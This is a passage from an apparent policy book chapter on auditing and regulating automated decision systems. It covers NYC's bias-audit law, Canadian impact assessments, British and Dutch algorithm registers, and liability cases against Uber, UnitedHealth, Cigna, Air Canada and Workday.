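Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants must get an independent audit of the software every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The employer pays the auditor, who compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate of 0.4 by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

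Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. An employer whose software selects women half as often as men can publish that result and keep using the software, although it may face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws. The city expected that publishing the results would lead employers to demand fairer software, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results.

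The law also exempts much of the software that employers use. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Human involvement removes the institutional safeguard, much as it does in Finland and the UK. An applicant cannot check whether the recruiters use their own judgment.

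For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required audit reports and notices in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates.

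The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such software, and others had decided that the law did not apply to theirs. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. To find out, a regulator would have to see how each employer made its hiring decisions.

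Publishing a bad result is also risky, because it may lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, but employers with worse results had reason to keep them private.

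### How much an auditor can leave out

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 practitioners and experts, including auditors. Most liked the law's purpose but thought it worked badly. Employers usually rent their software, and the vendor holds much of the data. One auditor described the vendor as an adversary that had to be pressed for records. The same auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Another auditor had a client that had no record of applicants' sex and had assumed that half were women.

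The auditors' independence was just as uncertain. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with, and some sold the same clients advice on how to improve. Two interviewees compared this with American financial auditing, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling clients certain other services. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. Close ties have one advantage, since an auditor who helps a client keep better records can do a better audit. But an auditor who hopes to sell the client advice later also has a reason to be lenient.

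Research on pollution suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A city could pay for bias audits in the same way by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. But fairness is harder to measure than pollution, so the city would also need to specify what the auditors should test.

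Gerchick and colleagues read all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check. Three quarters of the audits used records of real applicants. Another 16 per cent used "test data", which in some cases meant scores from a random number generator. Such an audit gives almost no evidence of how the software treats real people. Even an audit based on real records could pool data from several employers and include none from the employer that posted it.

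Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.9. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

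Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28 per cent could still have been below 0.8. These results are not findings of discrimination, but they show that a reassuring ratio may prove little. The law also lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

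Just over half of the published audits contained at least one unfavorable ratio (below 0.8). But one auditor gave "pass" verdicts even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it gave a failing verdict.

Auditors of public services have similar freedom to choose what they measure. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examines 37 British and European policy documents. Under these, organisations were generally expected to test AI systems but were left important choices about which measures to use and what results were acceptable. Yorke also had an older AI model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. All eight agreed with human coders between 68 and 70 per cent of the time, yet nearly a quarter of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Leaving out the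 questions on which the set-ups disagreed raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6 to 79 per cent without correcting any labels.

If benefits software behaved like this, an auditor might approve two versions with the same accuracy, even though one would give a woman a grant and the other would refuse the same woman. The auditor would have to compare the two versions' decisions on the same people to notice the difference.

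### Auditing the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

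The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt describe the department's response to the state audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells the bias audits the law requires, so it benefits from stricter enforcement. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff and review bias audits more carefully. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, saying that it had no evidence of widespread violations and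 that its resources were limited. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and had rarely used it.

The city has since given the department more money, more staff and a new commissioner known for strict enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks. More resources would let the department examine employers that posted nothing, which improving the audit reports would not make possible.

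### Power's objection that audits become ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave a general explanation for failures of this kind in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about the rapid spread of auditing in Britain to institutions such as hospitals and universities. An outsider can seldom judge such complicated work directly, so auditors examine the organisation's own systems for controlling it. The organisation then produces policies and records that auditors can check. Sometimes a separate compliance office handles the audit and the work itself hardly changes. Elsewhere, staff change their work to suit what the audit measures, even if it serves people worse. Either way, the audit reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more audits.

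Local Law 144 fits much of this description. An audit of randomly generated scores is a ritual, since its result would be the same however the software treated real applicants. But most employers the students examined did not perform even this kind of audit. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also said that audits had led companies to document their software and encouraged ordinary staff to ask questions about it, which is more than Power's theory would suggest.

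The Swedish auditors also examined controls more than individual decisions, as Power would predict, but they gave parliament little reassurance. They complained chiefly that the agencies checked their systems and neglected the decisions. They were free to say so partly because the agencies neither chose nor paid them, and the Dutch auditors who failed six of nine algorithms had the same freedom. But neither office can make an agency act, so a critical report may still become a ritual if parliament loses interest.

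SNAP quality control is the strongest challenge to the view that audits are empty. Examiners rework real cases to calculate a payment error rate, and a high rate can embarrass a state and will soon cost it millions. Power's other warning applies instead, because the money at stake gives states a strong incentive to organise their work around that rate, which leaves out applicants they wrongly refuse. Extending the financial penalty to wrongful refusals would remove the worst of this bias, though a state might then look for other ways to improve its reported error rates.

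The Comptroller's review is a partial answer to Power, because a second auditor exposed the weakness of the first. But the city mostly promised better procedures, training and written policies, which are easy for the next auditor to verify. It did not agree to fully investigate the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

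## What impact assessments and public registers reveal

Most outsiders cannot audit a decision system because they lack access to its data, so journalists, lawyers and applicants depend on what the organisation publishes, chiefly impact assessments and public register entries. Researchers have compared these documents with what applicants experienced, and have looked for systems that organisations left out.

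### How Canada assigns an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they start using a decision system. The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so a department cannot avoid the rule by pointing to the role of its staff, as an employer can under New York's bias audit law.

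The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The system's effects, such as those on people's rights, health and finances, account for 52 of these points and its data for 55. The other 62 depend on the project, the technology and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of these mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from its risk score:

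score = risk points ÷ 169

score with enough mitigation = 0.85 × risk points ÷ 169

The score sets the impact level, which determines what the department must do. The requirements in the table come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision | Expert reviewers | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software | None | Nobody in particular |
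| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software | At least one | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human | At least one | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Levels III and IV probably still require a human because of the effects expected at those levels. Appeals and audits mostly correct decisions after they have taken effect, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The directive also requires training courses for staff at these levels. But an official who approved everything the software proposed would still be making the final decision, so the rule doesn't exclude nominal review.

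The level depends on the total score, however, and not directly on whether the harm is reversible. A project with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, and 61 mitigation points is in Level III, where a human must make every final decision. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 45 per cent and software may decide alone. Better safeguards can justify more automation, but one more mitigation point cannot make an irreversible decision reversible. A system with the maximum 52 points for its effects and none for anything else would score 31 per cent, which is only Level II. No real system would score that way, but the example shows how much of the score depends on things other than harm.

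Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since departments get no credit for safeguards they cannot confirm. But it can understate risk on risk questions, because a department that never investigated a danger may score lower than one that did.

Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they launch it, and they must publish the second version. The Treasury Board can penalise departments that do not comply. Unlike Green's proposal, the directive does not let the public stop a system, and the Treasury Board, which enforces it, is part of the same government as the departments.

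### Visa applications and the people who made them

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort temporary visa applications from overseas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's impact assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and decides that some applicants are eligible. An officer then checks whether those applicants are admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility if something looks wrong. Only officers can refuse an application. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency also leaves refusals to its officers when its program cannot approve a claim.

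IRCC does not tell officers which rules the software uses or how it analysed an application. This should keep them from anchoring on its conclusions, as people did in some of the experiments on risk scores. But without that information, officers may also be unable to correct a mistake in the sorting the way Allegheny County's child-welfare workers corrected wrong scores.

The assessment put the system in Level II. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the software only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. Peer reviewers from the National Research Council, a federal research body, called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". They mainly assessed the modelling and said little about how officers make decisions. The model is a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series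 of questions that a person can follow. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5 per cent belonged to three topics specific to temporary visas: refusals, delays, and when and how to apply. One traveller sought a visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. A friend asked, "Is this not enough?" and posted the refusal letter, which said that the traveller's finances were insufficient for the purpose of the trip.

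Other applicants tried to predict how long they would wait. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, while another reported a wait of 270 days. IRCC had refused visas to a pregnant woman's parents. She wanted to try again so that they could help her around her due date in November, but feared that a second refusal would harm their later chances. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked how much money to show and whether to apply alone or with his wife and children.

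These posts show what applicants needed to know, and the official documents contained few answers to their questions. The posts do not show that the software delayed or harmed anyone, because people with problems are more likely to ask for advice, deleted posts were missing, and an applicant cannot tell how the software classified her. The assessment gave little detail about which facts the software uses, how it defines complexity, or how its sorting affects waiting times. It mentioned tests for gender bias but did not substantially address nationality or wealth, which applicants thought might matter most. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. IRCC also said it kept audit trails and had procedures for testing bias, but much of this was not public.

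Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the documents and applicants' experience. Experts could follow the decision tree, but applicants still had to guess how much money was enough. The documents presented a uniform procedure, while applicants believed that their passport and country affected their treatment. IRCC treated the effects as moderate and reversible, although a visa is of little use if it arrives after a birth or wedding the applicant hoped to attend. Faster processing may widen the last gap, because it helps the simplest cases most while people with complicated ones still wait.

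IRCC says officers make all refusals, yet the traveller's letter gave no figure for how much money would have been enough. The refusal suggests that a human decision-maker will not necessarily explain a decision. Since 2018, IRCC has also used a separate tool called Chinook to summarise files for officers. Immigration lawyers have complained that its standard refusal templates produce generic reasons. IRCC replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and makes no decisions. An assessment of the sorting software cannot show whether a vague letter came from an officer, a template or a policy. The applicant would have found it more useful to know what the officer thought was missing.

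### Britain's missing records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools for a public website. The government introduced it in November 2021, but few departments used it at first. Computer Weekly reports that the website held seven records in March 2024, when only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) puts the number of records at 59 by May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) puts it at 125.

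Nobody knows how many records there should be, because no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use, as the minister Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Government Departments*. The standard is a policy, not a law, but before a team can receive funding for a tool, it must promise to publish a record. This is weaker than Finland's requirement that an agency make a published deployment decision before its system goes live, because a team can spend the money before publishing its record.

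By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by that March. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the result as "a full picture" of central government services. But the exercise left out arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers, and any tools departments had not identified by then.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group, reports two such omissions at the Home Office, which decides asylum claims. One tool summarises asylum seekers' interviews and the other searches information about the countries they fled. Neither was on the ATRS website, and both could influence a decision about whether someone would be safe if returned. The search tool was in use by November 2025 and the Home Office had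 planned to launch the other in January 2026, so departments could have met their target without listing either.

Parliament has demanded that departments publish more records. The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* reports that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised departments for publishing only 33 records and asked for an update within six months. The number of records nearly quadrupled after the committee published its report, *Use of AI in Government*, in March 2025. Its criticism may have contributed, although the government had already made the standard mandatory for departments. The increase is not evidence that any department changed how it made decisions.

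### The Dutch register

The Dutch government's register is much larger. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Organisations had classed 41 of the systems as high-risk AI, 653 as "impactful", and the rest, more than half, as "other algorithms".

Participation is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register without publishing any. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published any. Some organisations may have nothing to report, but as with New York's bias audits, an outsider cannot tell which ones.

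Auditors can estimate how much a public register omits by asking organisations which systems they use. For *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the public register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, so the small number in the highest risk category may partly reflect how organisations chose to classify them.

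Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, passed or proposed motions about the slow progress, and departments promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. A ministerial letter to the chamber shows what such pressure can achieve. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published four algorithms over several years. A task force then identified 38 in use and published nine of them, bringing the total to 13. The agency gained a better idea of which algorithms it was running, although outsiders could still read about only some of them.

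Registration also depends on institutions having accurate information to publish. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights organisation, found that Dutch municipalities were poorly prepared to explain their algorithms or share the relevant documents. Most of the algorithms were meant to find people who might be breaking rules, and many were fairly simple. Municipalities regularly lacked a legal basis for using them, and some had done a superficial impact assessment or none. Bits of Freedom wants registration to be compulsory. Compulsory registration would expose more systems, but someone would still have to stop a municipality from using an algorithm without a legal basis.

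### Long lists with little detail

American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. The first version of the government's combined inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish their uses, so the inventory leaves out some of the systems with the most serious consequences.

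Errors in the lists are also common. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined earlier inventories. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 inventories had missing or inaccurate information. The auditors recommended that the agencies correct them, so publication led directly to a demand for better reporting, as it had in Britain and the Netherlands.

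The European Union collects far more detail about online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must submit a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they remove a post or restrict an account. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. When they compared these records with the platforms' own transparency reports, they found many inconsistencies, especially in the records from X.

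A researcher can use these records to see how often each platform says it relies on automation, or how quickly it acts. But the records do not include the posts themselves, so nobody can use them to check whether a platform was right to remove a particular joke or news report. They also omit decisions to leave a reported post up. Trujillo and his colleagues found faults in the platforms' reporting that a regulator could pursue, but they did not report that any platform had changed its moderation as a result.

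Publishing more information does not help if people cannot find or understand it. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find and not very informative.

### Why organisations write cautious assessments

Law professor Andrew Selbst offers an explanation in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which is mainly about private companies. A regulator wants an impact assessment to make the company consider possible harms early enough to prevent them, and to produce documents that regulators can learn from. Both depend on the company, because it has the technical knowledge and the information. The regulator therefore has to give it considerable freedom over what to investigate and how to describe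 the results.

The company will use this freedom with its own interests in mind. Preventing a harm may delay a product or make it less profitable. Writing about the harm may also be legally risky, because a person who later sues can argue that the company knew about it. Lawyers whose job is to limit liability then have a reason to favour narrow questions and reassuring answers. Compliance staff may turn an open-ended inquiry into a set of forms, and completing them becomes the goal.

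Governments have incentives comparable to companies' profit motive. In Canada, a high rating brings more work and requires a human to make the final decision. IRCC may have sincerely believed that its software had little effect on people's rights, but it wanted the system and also answered the questions that determined how strictly the system would be regulated. The Dutch auditors' finding about low-risk classifications shows that this problem occurs in governments as well as companies.

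Selbst expects impact assessments often to fail at preventing harm, but thinks they can still produce useful documents even if companies do not fully comply. Over time, the people who build these systems may also come to see documentation as a normal part of their job. He recommends that regulators learn how software teams operate and ask for information at points where those teams already review their work.

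### What outsiders can do with an imperfect document

A weak document can still help an outsider, because it commits the organisation to a statement that others can dispute. Because IRCC published its rating of "little to no impact", Das and colleagues could contrast it with the experience of people who had waited for months. Specialists are the most likely readers of such documents. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, quoted by the Open Government Partnership, argues that campaigners can use British records to explain algorithms to a public that does not read the records.

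The Home Office published an evaluation of its asylum tool trials, from which lawyers writing for the Open Rights Group learned that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate. They could also compare the department's conduct with the government's AI Playbook, under which departments should test their tools and keep meaningful human control. But the evaluation did not explain what counted as an inaccuracy. For the search tool, it reported only that 5 per cent of users lacked confidence in its accuracy, which is weak evidence of how often the tool was wrong.

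The lawyers also noted that the summary did not link to the interview passages it relied on. An official still decided each claim, but could not easily check the summary and might rely on an inaccurate account. Asylum seekers did not see the summary or know that software had written it, so they could not point out if it left out a threat they had described. The lawyers could find no published assessment of the tools' effects on equality or privacy, and no clear guidance telling officials to read all the original material.

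They argued from this evidence that the Home Office risked breaking several existing laws. Public bodies must make adequate enquiries before they act, which here could include finding out how often the tools were wrong and whether they made decisions worse. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires a rigorous examination when someone may face torture on return. A court could consider both arguments even though the UK has no general law on AI and the transparency standard is only a policy.

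The 9 per cent figure was useful because the department had measured something and published the result. A rating such as "moderate impact" is much less useful to a lawyer or auditor. Regulators could therefore ask for fewer general ratings and more results that an outsider can check, such as the error rate, how the department measured it and which groups it tested. Judging by Selbst's argument, organisations would then be more reluctant to publish, so a regulator would need the power to demand the results and check them against the original data. A legal opinion will change how the Home Office handles asylum claims only if somebody brings a case or persuades ministers to act.

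## What regulators and courts have made organisations pay for

Embarrassing findings in an audit or a public register have little financial effect on an organisation unless a court or regulator acts on them. Organisational liability makes the organisation pay. Employers have long been liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, so a victim doesn't need to find an employee who can afford to compensate her. In theory, an organisation that bears the cost of its decision systems' errors will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, whether that means testing the software, rewriting a rule or hiring reviewers. Because no individual has to be punished, staff should be less afraid to report faults than under the personal sanctions that worried Hirvonen.

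### When paying for errors prevents them

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For an organisation that makes wrong decisions, let d be the share of errors that somebody detects, p the share of detected errors that somebody proves in court, and L what the organisation pays for each proven error. Then:

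expected cost of an error to the organisation = d × p × L

Suppose one faulty rule causes 12,000 wrongful refusals, as in the earlier invented example, and each costs the applicant €500. Correcting the rule would cost €2 million and prevent €6 million of harm. But if applicants notice one error in ten and prove a fifth of those, the agency will pay only 240 claims, or €120,000, so it saves money by leaving the rule alone.

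Correcting the rule would become the cheaper choice only if each successful claim cost the agency more than €8,333. To make the agency bear the full harm, each would have to cost €25,000, the €500 loss divided by the 2 per cent chance of paying. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell derive this multiplier in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Courts in most countries award only the loss itself, so a regulator would have to make up the difference with a fine. The claims would cover €120,000 of the €6 million of harm, so if the regulator had only a one in ten chance of acting, the fine would have to be about €59 million.

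Liability works only if people detect errors and can prove them, and if the penalty is large enough. There must also be a defendant that they can legally sue and that can pay.

### Uber's fine for suspending drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It is the second-largest GDPR fine, after Meta's €1.2 billion, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts. It suspended drivers temporarily when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and removed some permanently when low ratings persisted, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. Stanciuc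 (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports that the software suspended some drivers because it concluded that they had taken needless detours to raise the fare. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief, and denies ever automating a permanent one.

The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the case and started investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines that resulted from the same complaint: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside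 the EU. The ruling on the suspensions came six years after the complaint and up to eight years after the suspensions.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment, so the fine may well shrink or disappear. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* cites an insurance broker's figures, which suggest that about 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is still being contested. CMS, a law firm that tracks the fines, records that a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2026 and sent the case back to the regulator.

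The Dutch regulator's fine is large enough to matter even to Uber. It equals about 1.85 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. It is harder to tell whether the fine prevented any wrongful suspensions. Uber told the Associated Press that it had discontinued the policies years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The violations ended after the investigation began, so the prospect of a fine may have helped end them, but so may the drivers' protests.

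The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22, because no human had taken part in the decisions to suspend drivers, and that it had told drivers too little about those decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority did not need to establish how many suspensions were mistaken, because the prohibition applies however accurate the software is. The fine therefore gives companies a strong reason to employ reviewers but no direct reason to make their software more accurate. It is good evidence that liability can enforce a requirement for human review, but it does not show liability working as a substitute for that requirement.

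The money goes to the Dutch state. A driver who wants compensation for lost earnings has to claim it separately and prove the loss.

### Insurers that promised a human decision

The best-known American lawsuit over automated refusals has a similar basis. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing care, and it lost nearly all the appeals over its refusals of that care. In November 2023 patients and the families of patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that the company had let the program replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what it will cover.

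The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The patients must therefore show that the insurer broke a promise of human review. They base their case for damages on the same promise, arguing in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid premiums for a review they never received. An insurer could avoid such a claim by promising less in next year's documents, while still refusing just as many patients.

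The case also shows how difficult proof can be. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies since 2017, its analyses of nH Predict, records of its internal AI review board, and documents on whether it had designed the program to replace doctors. UnitedHealth had objected that naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that the company must name those involved in denying coverage to 300 members. But it may withhold the program's source code, data and rules. That is reasonable in a dispute about who made the decisions, though it leaves the patients few ways to test whether the program was accurate.

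They do have some evidence about outcomes. The court cites a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is suggestive, but a higher rate could include justified refusals. The claim that the program has a 90 per cent error rate is weaker, because the figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed and so has the selection problem described earlier. Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the claim was circulating again on social media in September 2026.

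The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a nationwide class. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after they sued. UnitedHealth still has other defences, including the argument that the patients did not complete the mandatory appeal process, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025). If that argument succeeds, patients who were too ill to appeal may also be unable to sue.

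At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors did sign the refusals. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the company's software flagged claims for treatments that did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and that doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that nobody went without care because the review came after treatment. Patients who sued in California argue that their plans entitled them to a doctor's judgment, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. If they win, Cigna will have paid for conducting a review in name only. Regulators have found this practice hard to detect from outside, and journalists discovered it here through internal documents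 and former employees.

### Liability for the result

Two other cases come closer to what the theory requires, because each claim is about what the software did rather than whether a human was involved.

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who was planning to travel to a funeral, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the site said the opposite, and the airline refused him the discount. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built or supervised the chatbot.

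The tribunal awarded him C$812, including interest and fees. He could prove his case because he had kept a screenshot, and he could afford to bring it because the tribunal is cheap and operates online. But if only one misled customer in a hundred won the same amount, the airline would pay an average of about C$8 per misled customer, which would give it little reason to test a chatbot thoroughly.

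*Mobley v. Workday* could be very expensive for Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that the software disproportionately rejects people like him. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the screening to it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

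The two rulings let applicants sue the company that has the data and can change the software. New York's bias audit law failed to reach that company. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. An employer cannot defeat this kind of claim just by adding a recruiter who approves the software's rejections.

| Case | Alleged or established wrong | Would accurate software have been a defence? | Status |
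|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Suspending drivers without human involvement | No | Fined in August 2026, appeal pending |
| UnitedHealth | Letting software replace the promised staff | No | Request for a class action due by 31 December 2026 |
| Cigna | Refusing claims that doctors had not read | Probably not | Part of the case allowed to continue in March 2025 |
| Workday | Disproportionately rejecting some groups | Only if it was also fair to those groups | Age claim allowed on behalf of others in May 2025 |
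| Air Canada | Giving a customer wrong information | Yes | C$812 awarded in February 2024 |

### What the new European rules cover

The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective software, but mainly when the software causes physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive it replaces. A person who sues must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

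The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it does not. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. A manufacturer would find it harder to keep its source code out of such a case than UnitedHealth did.

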